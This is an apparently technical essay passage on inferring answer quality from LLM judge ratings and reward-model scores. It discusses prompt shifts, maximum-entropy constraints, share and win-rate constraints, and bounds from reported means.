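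Keeping responses at random would give a rating of 2.85, and a perfect selection would give 3.81. At the larger size, including the correct mean ratings improved the selection by 0.118 over leaving them out (95% interval 0.072 to 0.160), with an improvement in all five matched pairs of models. But the models without mean ratings were the most accurate at comparing responses to the same prompt, so a benchmark that makes only those comparisons would have picked the wrong models for this task.

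The researchers also trained models on pairs from a second dataset, HelpSteer2, and included the Bradley–Terry loss. When the larger models selected HelpSteer responses, the set kept by models trained with correct means was rated 3.22, compared with 3.04 for models trained with Bradley–Terry. This comparison is less controlled because the models also differed in their accuracy within prompts.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski could not change the training of models that other developers had released, so they changed the scores. They took twelve reference responses to each prompt, written by two small language models, and subtracted their average score from the score of every response to that prompt. This *centering* keeps the order within each prompt and removes any arbitrary shift in that prompt's scores. If the shifts were meaningless, centering should have improved the selection.

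| Reward model | Training data | Rating of kept responses | Change after centering | Share of responses replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | Pairs | 3.27 | −0.33 | 50% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | Pairs | 3.24 | −0.26 | 50% |
| Tulu 3 8B | Pairs | 3.20 | −0.15 | 38% |
| ArmoRM 8B | Ratings | 3.33 | −0.13 | 28% |
| URM 8B | Ratings | 3.28 | −0.15 | 31% |
| DPA Mistral 7B | Ratings | 3.31 | −0.07 | 23% |

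Centering made the selection worse for all six models. With the first Skywork model, the responses that centering added had an average rating of 2.65, while those it removed had averaged 3.31. The loss was no smaller for models trained on pairs, whose zeros the likelihood does not determine, than for models trained on ratings. WildReward's satisfaction labels should give it a common zero. The responses it selected had an average rating of 3.24, which fell by 0.17 after centering, a loss similar to the others. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 as judges, the average fell by 0.10 and 0.22.

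Two other tests gave mostly similar results. On a test of following exact instructions, centering reduced compliance among kept responses by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models. On news summaries, it reduced the amount of important content for five of the six, though one of those five reductions could be due to chance. The loss was smaller when the reference responses came from a different small model, so some of it may come from poor estimates of each prompt's zero.

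#### From order to amounts

Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores leaves the likelihood unchanged, but these experiments show that such shifts in trained models are not random. Prompts with better answers tend to get higher scores. The results therefore support comparing responses across prompts. However, because selecting the top 30% uses only the order of the scores, they do not show that a difference of 1 between prompts represents as much quality as a difference of 1 within a prompt, which an average also requires.

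There is evidence that reward models exaggerate the differences between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated how much of the variance in scores lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. On HelpSteer, the share between prompts was 45–65% for eighteen released scorers and 26% for the human ratings. Noise in the ratings lowers the human share, and correcting for it gives estimates from 32% to 55%. The difference is clearer on HelpSteer2, where the human share is close to zero but the six reward models in the table have shares of 34–64%.

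The researchers also split the HelpSteer2 prompts with a single user message into a longer and a shorter half. Every released reward model gave lower scores to responses to the longer prompts, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, but people rated the responses in the two halves about equally helpful. A system's average reward could therefore fall because its users started writing longer prompts.

Part of the variance in scores between prompts comes from what the responses to each prompt have in common, such as their topic. When the researchers replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, scores for responses to the same original prompt still clustered. But across HelpSteer prompts, the correlation between average scores and average human ratings dropped from 0.40–0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. The part of the shifts that tracks human ratings seems to depend on giving the reward model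 the real prompt.

A judge that rates each answer separately has no free shift in its training objective, but evidence about its scores can still mix differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 rate four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100, and compared the ratings with reference scores supplied with the data. The overall correlation was 0.47, but the correlation within prompts was only 0.27. Prompt averages accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's ratings and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Agreement about the prompt averages therefore contributes about 0.41 of the overall 0.47.

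As a result, using the judge to pick the best of the four answers achieved only 21% of the possible improvement over picking at random. Landesberg adds that an overall correlation can still be appropriate for comparing systems across many prompts. If an average is meant to describe quality on a given mix of prompts, agreement on the prompt averages is relevant evidence. It is much weaker evidence about a gain over reference responses, which depends on differences within prompts.

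An evaluator can test a common zero by applying a fixed threshold to new data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose the threshold that kept 30% of responses on one half of HelpSteer. It kept 26–35% on the other half, but 46–60% on HelpSteer2 for five of the six reward models. The responses in HelpSteer2 come from other systems and may be better, so the evaluator also needs human ratings of a sample from both datasets. If responses with the same score have clearly different average ratings in the two datasets, a mean reward from one cannot be used to describe quality in the other.

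## Moving from a sample average to an expected value

The mean in a results table describes scores that a judge or reward model has already given, while the expected value in a constraint usually concerns an answer that nobody has scored yet. Even if the scale is sound, an analyst needs a reason to set the two equal.

If someone picks one of 100 already rated answers at random and the ratings average 7.3, the expected rating is exactly 7.3. Porta Mana (2017), in *Maximum-entropy from the probability calculus*, warns that a question about a new trial is fundamentally different. His example is a die that averages 5 over two rolls. The rolls must have been two 5s, or a 4 and a 6, so neither was a 1. Maximum entropy with an expected value of 5 assigns probability 0.02 to a 1 and 0.48 to a 6. The 0.02 is wrong for the two old rolls, and the 0.48 has little basis for a third roll, because two high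 rolls are little reason to doubt that the die is ordinary.

### The constraint rule

*The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle* (Uffink, 1996) examines rules for turning data into constraints. The usual rule sets the expected value equal to the observed average. Uffink points out that other rules can give very different probabilities, and finds an argument Jaynes gave for the usual rule unsatisfactory.

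Jaynes's argument combines maximum entropy with maximum likelihood. It starts from the distributions that maximum entropy can produce, p_k = q_k exp(λf_k) / Z(λ), and looks for the λ that makes the observed scores most probable. For n independent scores with average f̄, the log-probability of the scores is

n(λf̄ − log Z(λ)) + terms without λ.

Setting the derivative to zero gives d log Z / dλ = f̄. The left side is the expected value of f, so the best-fitting distribution is the one for which the expected value of f equals the observed average.

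The algebra is correct, but even the physicist Ariel Caticha, who defends maximum entropy, thinks it falls short of justifying the rule. In *Entropic Inference* (2012), he objects that the argument assumes f is the right quantity to put in the exponent. An analyst who has the scores also knows the average of their squares and cubes, and the same argument would justify constraining either of those instead. Choosing the family with f_k = k amounts to Shalizi's assumption that the mean is a sufficient statistic. Porta Mana points out an awkward consequence: anyone who believes this must ignore all further averages from the same data when predicting new scores. Under this assumption, learning the mean square in the earlier example with two analysts could not have changed the probability of a rating of at least 8 from 0.56 to 0.42.

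Caticha also objects that Jaynes left out the prior for λ. With a prior density π(λ), the most probable λ satisfies

expected value of f = f̄ + (1/n) · d log π(λ) / dλ.

The last term shrinks as n grows, but it can matter in small samples. Suppose the analyst's prior for λ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, so each rating is probably between 0.82 and 1.22 times as likely as the one below it. The table compares the resulting expected label with the one from Laplace's rule, (nf̄ + 55) / (n + 10), which treats every distribution over the ten labels as equally plausible beforehand.

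| Ratings averaging 7.3 | Usual rule | Normal prior for λ | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.30 | 6.87 | 6.40 |
| 100 | 7.30 | 7.24 | 7.14 |
| 1,000 | 7.30 | 7.29 | 7.28 |

With a thousand ratings the choice of rule hardly matters. With ten, it can change the expected label by almost a point.

### Friedman and Shimony's objection

Bayesians who learn that an event A has happened update by *conditioning*, which means replacing each probability P(k) with P(k | A). Maximum entropy gives the same result when the constraint is that A has probability 1. The distribution of least relative entropy to q is then the conditional distribution, q_k / q(A) for the outcomes in A. Caticha (2021), in *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities*, treats the two methods as special cases of a single one.

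However, "the expected value is r" is not an event among the faces of a die, so conditioning on it requires a larger space of possibilities that includes facts about the die. In 1971 Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony asked what prior beliefs someone would need for conditioning in such a space to give the maximum entropy answer for every r.

A die with faces 1, 2 and 3 is enough to show the problem. Knowing nothing about it, we give each face probability 1/3. After we learn r, maximum entropy gives the face 2 a probability of

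p_2 = x² / (x + x² + x³) = 1 / (1/x + 1 + x).

Since x + 1/x is at least 2, and equals 2 only when x = 1, p_2 is below 1/3 for every r except 2. Under conditioning, our current probability of 1/3 must be the average of the probabilities we might hold after learning r, weighted by how likely we think each r is. An average of numbers no greater than 1/3 can equal 1/3 only if they all equal 1/3. We must therefore have been certain that r was 2, although we claimed to know nothing about the die.

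Teddy Seidenfeld stressed in 1986 that the objection also applies when the starting distribution q is not uniform. The average of q_k exp(λf_k) / Z(λ) over the possible values of λ must then equal q_k, so the average of exp(λf_k) / Z(λ) must be 1 for every outcome that q allows. Unless λ is certain to be 0, that average is a strictly convex function of f_k, and such a function can take the same value at no more than two points. So if f takes three or more values, λ must be 0 with probability 1. This conclusion doesn't follow for pass/fail verdicts, which have only two values.

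### Two answers for an average of 2

We can also condition without being certain of r. In the rival analysis, every set of probabilities (p_1, p_2, p_3) for the three-sided die is equally plausible. If the expected value is 2, then p_1 and p_3 must both equal some t, and p_2 = 1 − 2t. Every t from 0 to 1/2 is equally plausible, so t averages 1/4 and the faces get probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, whereas maximum entropy gives each face 1/3.

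Both analyses begin with a probability of 1/3 for each face, but they assume different things about the die. The maximum entropy answer follows if every long sequence of rolls is equally probable beforehand, as it would be for a fair die. A long-run average of 2 is then expected, and learning it leaves each probability at 1/3. In the rival analysis, a die that always shows a 2 is as plausible as a fair one. Learning that the expected value is 2 rules out dice that lean towards 1 or 3, which makes a die that favours 2 more likely. If r had been close to 1 or 3 instead, the probability of a 2 would have fallen towards 0. Averaged over all values of r, that probability is still 1/3, as conditioning requires.

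Physical symmetry is a good reason to prefer equal thirds for a real die, but the rival assumption may be more sensible for an unfamiliar machine that prints 1, 2 or 3. It also distinguishes an observed average from an expected value. Two rolls that average 2 are either two 2s or a 1 and a 3. If we know only their average, the rival assumption gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 that the next roll is 1, 2 or 3. These approach 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 as the number of rolls grows and the average stays at 2.

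### The defenders' replies

The philosopher Brian Skyrms argued in 1985 that maximum entropy is a form of conditioning on the space of long sequences. Seidenfeld answered that this works only if we are practically certain of the average in advance. Yu (2025), in *Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Conditioning Under Extended Space*, defends Skyrms by distinguishing probability 1 from logical certainty. Almost all long sequences of rolls of a fair die have an average close to the die's expected value, but the others remain in the space, and we can still condition on them. The physicist Arthur Hobson made a similar reply in 1972, calling maximum entropy predictions the best available from the data rather than deductions from it.

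Yu also argues that every larger space implies prior beliefs about what the evidence will be. The rival analysis implies them too, since it makes an expected value of 2 more likely than one near 1 or 3. If implying such beliefs were a fault, nobody could condition on this kind of information.

That is a fair defence of having prior beliefs about the average, but these particular beliefs are hard to accept for a judge's ratings. If every sequence of ratings from 1 to 10 were equally probable, 100 ratings would average 7.3 or more about once in ten billion attempts, yet judges often give averages that high. Even with a starting distribution taken from past ratings, such as the earlier example with a mean of 6.9, an average of 7.3 over 100 answers is nearly four standard errors away. Treating the new ratings as independent draws from the old distribution doesn't allow for one system being better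 than another.

Porta Mana shows how to relax the assumption. Suppose the analyst thinks the long-run frequencies p are probably near q, with a prior density proportional to exp(−L · D(p‖q)), where a larger L means a stronger belief. If L is large and the number of observations is much larger still, conditioning on the average gives approximately the maximum entropy distribution. If L is much larger than the number of observations, the prediction stays close to q almost regardless of the data. The maximum entropy approximation also requires many more observations than possible outcomes, so it is doubtful with 100 ratings on ten labels.

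Caticha rejects the premise of the three-sided die argument because, if we know nothing about the die, we have no reason to single out the expected number of spots. In *Entropic Inference*, Caticha replaces the spots 1, 2 and 3 with the values 2, 3 and 1. Averaging the maximum entropy distributions over an unknown expected value then makes face 1 less probable than the others, whereas with the original values it made face 2 less probable. Averaging this way therefore makes sense only if we already know which quantity matters for this die, and in that case we should not have started by giving each face a probability of one third.

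This reply also limits how far we can rely on maximum entropy when the constraint is a published average. Caticha separates cases where we know that a quantity captures what is relevant from cases where we merely happen to know its expected value. In the second kind, the method gives the best prediction under the circumstances, but that prediction isn't guaranteed to be good. A mean rating usually belongs to the second kind at best, because the evaluator chose to report it for convenience and it is a sample average rather than an expected value.

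### Using a published average

If the individual scores exist, an analyst should use their histogram. *The Art of Probability Assignment* (2012) points out that the maximum entropy principle requires using all available information, and that reducing ten measurements to their mean discards what they show about the variance. In the earlier histogram with a mean of 7.3, the judge gave 45 of 100 answers at least an 8. That share has a standard error of √(0.45 × 0.55 / 100) ≈ 0.05, so a rough 95% range for the probability of a score of at least 8 is 0.35 to 0.55. The maximum entropy estimate from the mean alone is 0.56, just outside that range.

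If only the mean is available, the analyst should ask for the number of items n and the standard deviation s of their scores. The standard error of the mean is s/√n. For 100 items with a mean of 7.3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error is 1.5/10 = 0.15, so two standard errors either side of the mean gives a range of 7.0 to 7.6 for the expected label. The table shows the inferred probability of a rating of at least 8 across this range, starting from a uniform distribution over the ten labels.

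| Expected label | From the mean alone | From the mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 7.00 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| 7.15 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| 7.30 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| 7.45 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 7.60 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

Sampling error moves the first estimate by about 0.05 in either direction. Adding the standard deviation as a constraint lowers the middle estimate by 0.10, so it is worth asking for the standard deviation even when the sample is large. These ranges don't include uncertainty about the starting distribution.

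If analysts replace an expected label of 7.3 with a range of 7.0 to 7.6, they should maximise entropy separately at several means in that range and report the range of answers. Maximising entropy once over the whole range would select the distribution with mean 7.0, because that end is closest to the uniform distribution's mean of 5.5. The single answer would then be 0.51, and it would fall further if the sample were smaller and the range wider.

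*Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2005) gives the constraint's value a probability distribution that narrows as the sample grows, and carries that uncertainty through to the estimated probabilities. If the expected label is normally distributed around 7.3 with a standard deviation of 0.15, the estimate from the mean alone is centred on 0.56 with a standard deviation of about 0.025. *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (2024) similarly allows constraints that hold only within some tolerance.

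### Items and repeated ratings

The n in the standard error is the number of independent items, not the number of ratings. Suppose the variance of 2.25 in the example consists of 2.00 from differences between answers and 0.25 from a judge's variation between runs. With m answers and r ratings of each, the standard error is

√(2.00/m + 0.25/(m·r)).

| Answers | Ratings of each | Total ratings | Standard error |
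|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.14 |

Ten answers with ten ratings each give a range of 6.4 to 8.2 for the expected label, so the probability inferred from the mean alone ranges from 0.42 to 0.72. Dividing 1.5 by √100 would make this evaluation look three times as precise as it is. Repeating the ratings shows how a judge would score the same ten answers again, but not how good the system's other answers are. Collecting several answers to one prompt causes a milder form of the same problem, because the same misinterpretation of the prompt may affect all of them. An evaluator can avoid this by averaging the scores for each prompt and calculating the standard error from those averages.

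A standard error also measures only the random variation from sampling items of the same kind. Conditioning in Porta Mana's model requires the trials to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order or identity makes no difference to the inference. Test questions and users' questions often fail this requirement. Suppose 80% of the test questions are short, with an average rating of 7.6, and the rest are long, with an average of 6.1. The overall average is 7.3. If half the users' questions are long, their expected label is 6.85, which is three standard errors lower. Testing a thousand more questions in the original proportions would shrink the standard error, but the average would stay near 7.3.

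If users ask short and long questions in different proportions from the test, the analyst can weight the average score for each type by the users' proportions, provided that the users' questions of each type are otherwise like those in the test. The judge, its prompt and its temperature must also be the same as in the test.

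## Using constraints that need only order

If nobody can show that the steps between a judge's labels are equal, an evaluator should ask for the number of answers with each label instead of the mean. The next most useful figures are the shares of answers at or above each of two or three labels. If nobody can show that a reward model's scores share a common zero, the evaluator should ask how often a system's response scores higher than a fixed reference response to the same prompt. If only the mean is available, it still bounds the probabilities.

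### Shares as constraints

The share of answers rated at least 8 is an expected value. Let f_k be 1 for the labels 8, 9 and 10, and 0 for the rest, so that Σ p_k f_k = p_8 + p_9 + p_10. Squaring the labels changes "at least 8" to "at least 64", but the same answers count. Any increasing recoding likewise leaves the share unchanged.

To find the maximum entropy solution, divide the labels into bands, such as 1–7 and 8–10. Let Q_j be the probability that the starting distribution q gives to band j, and s_j the share that the constraint requires. For any p that meets the constraints, the relative entropy splits into two parts:

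D(p‖q) = Σ s_j log(s_j / Q_j) + Σ s_j D(p within band j ‖ q within band j).

The constraints fix the first part. The second part is zero if p has the same proportions within each band as q, and positive otherwise. The solution is therefore

p_k = q_k · s_j / Q_j for every label k in band j.

Tallman and West (2022), in *On Entropic Tilting and Predictive Conditioning*, derive the same result from the exponential formula. They work on forecasting, where "entropic tilting" means adjusting a forecast as little as possible to meet constraints on expected values. They point out that constraints on band probabilities always have a solution if q gives every band some probability, whereas a constraint on a mean may have none.

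In the earlier histogram of 100 ratings with a mean of 7.3, 45% of the ratings are at least 8 and 95% are at least 6. The table shows what an analyst would infer from one or both of these shares, starting from a uniform distribution or from the judge's past ratings of other systems.

| Label | Histogram | Uniform start, share at 8 | Uniform start, shares at 6 and 8 | Past ratings | Past ratings, share at 8 |
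|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4, each | 0 | 0.079 | 0.010 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.079 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.079 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.079 | 0.250 | 0.25 | 0.196 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.079 | 0.250 | 0.35 | 0.275 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative entropy of histogram | 0 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

For the last column, labels up to 7 made up 0.70 of the past ratings, and labels from 8 up made up 0.30. Multiplying each share in the first group by 0.55/0.70 and each share in the second by 0.45/0.30 gives the required totals of 0.55 and 0.45.

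The constraint now makes the inferred probability of a rating of at least 8 correct, but probabilities at other thresholds still depend on q. The inferred probability of a rating of at least 9 is 0.30 when q is uniform and 0.075 when q comes from past ratings, while the true share is 0.10. An analyst should ask for the share at the threshold that matters for the decision.

A median provides less information than a share. If the median label is 7, at least half the ratings are 7 or lower and at least half are 7 or higher. The uniform distribution meets the first condition, but it gives labels of 7 or higher a total probability of only 0.4. Tallman and West show that when q falls short of a lower bound like this, the closest distribution that satisfies the bound meets it exactly. The total therefore rises from 0.4 to 0.5, so each label from 7 to 10 gets 0.125, and the probability of a label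 of at least 8 is 0.375.

Share constraints also avoid some difficulties that mean constraints have:

- The solution from a uniform start doesn't depend on the measure of spread. Abbas, in *Maximum Entropy Distributions between Upper and Lower Bounds*, proves that, given bounds on probabilities or cumulative probabilities, maximising any sum of identical concave functions of the probabilities gives the same distribution. Logical entropy, which gave different answers from ordinary entropy for the die with a known average, therefore agrees with it here.
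- Results from several judges are easy to combine. Bajgiran, Mardikoraem and Soofi (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Distributions with Quantile Information*, study forecasters who each assign probabilities to the same intervals. Averaging their probabilities and then maximising entropy gives the same distribution as maximising entropy for each forecaster and then averaging. This is not generally true of means.
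- Friedman and Shimony's objection doesn't apply. Our current q_k must be the average of q_k s_j / Q_j over the values of s_j that we consider possible. This requires only that s_j be equal to Q_j on average, so we need not have been certain of the share in advance.

The share of scores that pass a threshold does not correct for a severe judge, who will give fewer 8s for the same answers. The threshold must also mean the same thing on every prompt, so the share of reward scores above 1 is as vulnerable to prompt shifts as their mean.

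### Shares as targets for generated text

Engineers have used share constraints to control what a language model writes. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, started with a version of GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of the biographies it generated were about women. They required this share to be 50% and looked for the distribution of texts with the least relative entropy to the original model. By the formula above, each biography of a woman should become 0.5/0.074 ≈ 6.8 times as probable and every other biography 0.54 times as probable.

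This solution defines a probability for each complete text but doesn't provide a way to generate text word by word, so Khalifa and colleagues trained a model to approximate it. The share of women rose to about 36%. In another experiment, they set four targets together. One was to raise the share of biographies about science from 1.5% to 40%, but the share reached only about 20%. The constraints had an exact solution in theory, and the shortfall came from the training.

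*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) considers a share of 100%. Its target for a model that writes mathematical proofs removes every incorrect proof and keeps the relative probabilities of the correct ones. The paper argues that ordinary reward training concentrates on a few of the correct proofs. A model trained with a heavier penalty for missing proofs solved more theorems within 256 attempts but was somewhat less accurate on single attempts.

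In *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025) applied constraints to models of proteins, images and text. In one experiment, they coded the main character of each children's story as −1 for male, 0 for ambiguous and 1 for female, and required a mean of 0 for each profession, which is equivalent to requiring equal shares of male and female characters. One of their two methods left less than a third as much imbalance as the 2020 method, but it changed the model more.

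Rare features remain difficult to control. In a simulation that aimed to halve an outcome's probability, the methods removed 80–90% of the error when the initial probability was 1 in 100, but only about half when it was 1 in 1,000. Anyone estimating the solution from samples needs enough examples in every band.

### Win rates against a fixed reference

For a reward model, choose one reference response z to each prompt x. Score a response y as

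w(x, y) = 1 if r(x, y) > r(x, z), ½ if they are equal, and 0 otherwise.

The *win rate* is the expected value of w over prompts and responses. A prompt shift b(x) adds the same amount to r(x, y) and r(x, z), so it can't change which is larger. An increasing recoding can't either, even if the recoding differs from prompt to prompt. The win rate therefore needs neither equal steps nor a common zero. (Counting a tie as half a win does place it midway between a win and a loss, so it is better to report ties separately if there are many.)

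An analyst can use a win rate as an expectation constraint in the same way as a share. Keeping the mix of prompts fixed gives

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(λ w(x, y)) / Z_x(λ).

If there are no ties, this multiplies the odds of winning by exp(λ) on every prompt and leaves the relative probabilities of the winning responses unchanged. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and the starting model beats the reference response 50% of the time on the first and 10% on the second, for an overall win rate of 30%. If another system's overall win rate is 50%, then exp(λ) = 3, and its inferred win rates are 75% on the first prompt and 25% on the second.

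*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compares each response with fresh responses from the starting model instead of with one fixed response. Each response's value u is the share of the starting model's responses that it beats. If ties are negligible, the starting model's own values of u are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, whatever the reward model's scale. Requiring a win rate of 0.7 over the starting model gives u a density proportional to exp(2.67u) for the new system, so about 25% of its responses would rank among the top 10% of the starting model's.

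One drawback of win rates is that they depend on the reference. In the recoding check, system P has fewer poor answers and system Q has more excellent ones. If every reference answer has a rating of 7, P's win rate is 0.45 + 0.35/2 = 0.625, while Q's is 0.45 + 0.20/2 = 0.55. If every reference answer has a rating of 9, P's win rate is 0.05 and Q's is 0.175. Both results are correct, so an evaluator has to say which reference they used.

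Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured how much the choice of reference model matters. They had judges compare 22 language models on 750 prompts, using each model in turn as the reference. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the correlation between the resulting ranking and a human one ranged from 0.32 to 0.58, depending on the reference. The worst reference was o3, the strongest model in the set. It beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, and those prompts provided little information about how the others compared. Models from the middle of the ranking usually made better references.

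The other drawback is that a narrow win counts as much as a large one. Suppose each reference answer needs 20 minutes of editing, while a new system's answers need 19 minutes on nine prompts and 60 on the tenth. The new system's win rate is 90%, but its answers need 231 minutes of editing in total, compared with 200 for the reference answers.

### Bounds from a mean label

If the mean label of 7.3 is the only figure available, an analyst can still work out which probabilities it rules out. Let s be the probability of a label of at least 8. Labels in that group average between 8 and 10, and the rest average between 1 and 7. The overall mean must therefore satisfy

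8s + 1(1 − s) ≤ 7.3 ≤ 10s + 7(1 − s).

The left inequality gives s ≤ 6.3/7 = 0.9, and the right gives s ≥ 0.3/3 = 0.1. The two distributions in the opening example reach these limits. Mixing them keeps the mean at 7.3 and can produce any value of s in between.

For a threshold t, the same argument gives a lower bound of (8.3 − t)/(11 − t), or 0 if that is negative, and an upper bound of 6.3/(t − 1), or 1 if that exceeds 1.

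| Event | Lower bound | Upper bound | Maximum entropy, uniform start | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 6 | 0.46 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| At least 7 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| At least 8 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| At least 9 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0 |

The maximum entropy probability of 0.56 for a score of at least 8 lies near the middle of a wide range. Unlike that probability, the bounds of the range don't depend on a starting distribution. If a developer will release a system only when the probability of a score of at least 8 exceeds one half, a mean of 7.3 isn't enough to decide whether to release it.

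Bounds from different true facts never contradict each other. The mean squared label of 54.3 from the same histogram limits the probability to between 0.10 and 0.85, which is compatible with the range from 0.10 to 0.90. The maximum entropy estimates from those two averages disagree, at 0.50 and 0.56.

The two averages together narrow the range to between 0.11 and 0.67. The upper end occurs when two thirds of the labels are 8, 30% are 6 and the rest are 5. The mean and a median of 7 together give a range of 0.10 to 0.50. This upper end is lower because at most half the labels can be 8 or higher when the median is 7.

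### Reporting a range over recodings

Bounds on label probabilities don't resolve uncertainty about the quality each label represents. If a conclusion is about average quality, an evaluator can calculate it under every recoding they consider plausible and report the lowest and highest results. This involves four steps:

1. Fix the zero and the unit, for instance by giving label 1 a quality of 1 and label 10 a quality of 10.
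2. State which steps between neighbouring labels are plausible, preferably before comparing the systems.
3. Find the steps that make the result as low and as high as possible.
4. Publish both results alongside the one for equal steps.

In one simple set of recodings, the largest step is at most twice the smallest. If d_k is the difference between two systems' shares at or above label k, the difference in average quality is the sum of each step times its d_k. This sum is highest when the steps with the largest d_k are twice as large as the others, and lowest when the steps with the smallest d_k are twice as large. An evaluator can sort the steps by d_k and try doubling the first one, the first two, and so on.

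Here are the results for P, Q and R from the earlier recoding check.

| Result | Equal steps | Largest step at most twice the smallest | Any increasing recoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| P's share of at least 8 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| P's average quality | 7.3 | 6.1 to 8.2 | 1 to 10 |
| P's lead over Q | 0.15 | −0.08 to 0.41 | −1.35 to 1.35 |
| P's lead over R | 0.90 | 0.56 to 1.21 | −1.35 to 2.25 |

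(The ranges in the last column exclude their endpoints, which would require some steps to be zero.)

P's lead over R has the same sign throughout the restricted set, but its lead over Q does not. The restriction is fairly strict, since no recoding in the set departs from equal steps by more than about 0.12 on Kaiser and Lepinteur's cost measure, which is below the average they found in people. An evaluator without evidence about the particular judge should also report results for a wider set.

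If the analyst knows only P's mean label, they must consider every distribution with that mean as well as every recoding. P's average quality could then be anywhere from 5.9 to 8.4 in the restricted set. Knowing the histogram narrows this range only slightly, because most of the uncertainty is about the steps.

Assigning probabilities to the recodings and reporting an average result hides how the results differ between recodings, which the range is meant to show. The probability-weighted average of several increasing recodings is also an increasing recoding, and the expected difference between two systems' means equals the difference under that one recoding.

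### When the size of a difference matters

Order-only constraints can waste information, because a single share can describe the labels less well than their mean does. In the example with a uniform start, the relative entropy of the histogram was 0.85 after constraining the share at 8 and 0.70 after constraining the mean.

Ignoring the size of wins also makes real differences harder to detect. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many prompts an evaluator needs to detect a small difference between two systems when each is compared with a reference. A sign test, which counts only which system did better on each prompt, needs about 1,143 prompts, while a test that also uses how clearly each system beat or lost to the reference needs about 930. The second test requires stronger assumptions because it compares the sizes of differences between verdicts.

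Much of the first loss can be avoided by using the shares at all nine thresholds, which together determine the complete histogram of a system's labels and therefore the mean label. Neither the shares nor the mean label shows how large each step in quality is. Using the mean adds the assumption that the steps are equal, which can make an estimate more precise if it is nearly right.

Many decisions don't require knowing how much better one rating is than the next. A developer who rejects every answer rated below 8 needs to know what share of answers will pass. One who picks the better of two responses to a prompt needs to know only their order.

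The size of a gain or loss matters when gains and losses add up, as an editor's working hours do, or when deciding whether an improvement is worth its price. A 90% win rate cannot show whether the new system in the editing example saves time. For each system, the evaluator should time how long it takes to edit a sample of answers with each label, and constrain the expected minutes instead of the mean label. If timing the answers would be too expensive, the evaluator can check whether any plausible recoding of the labels would change the decision.
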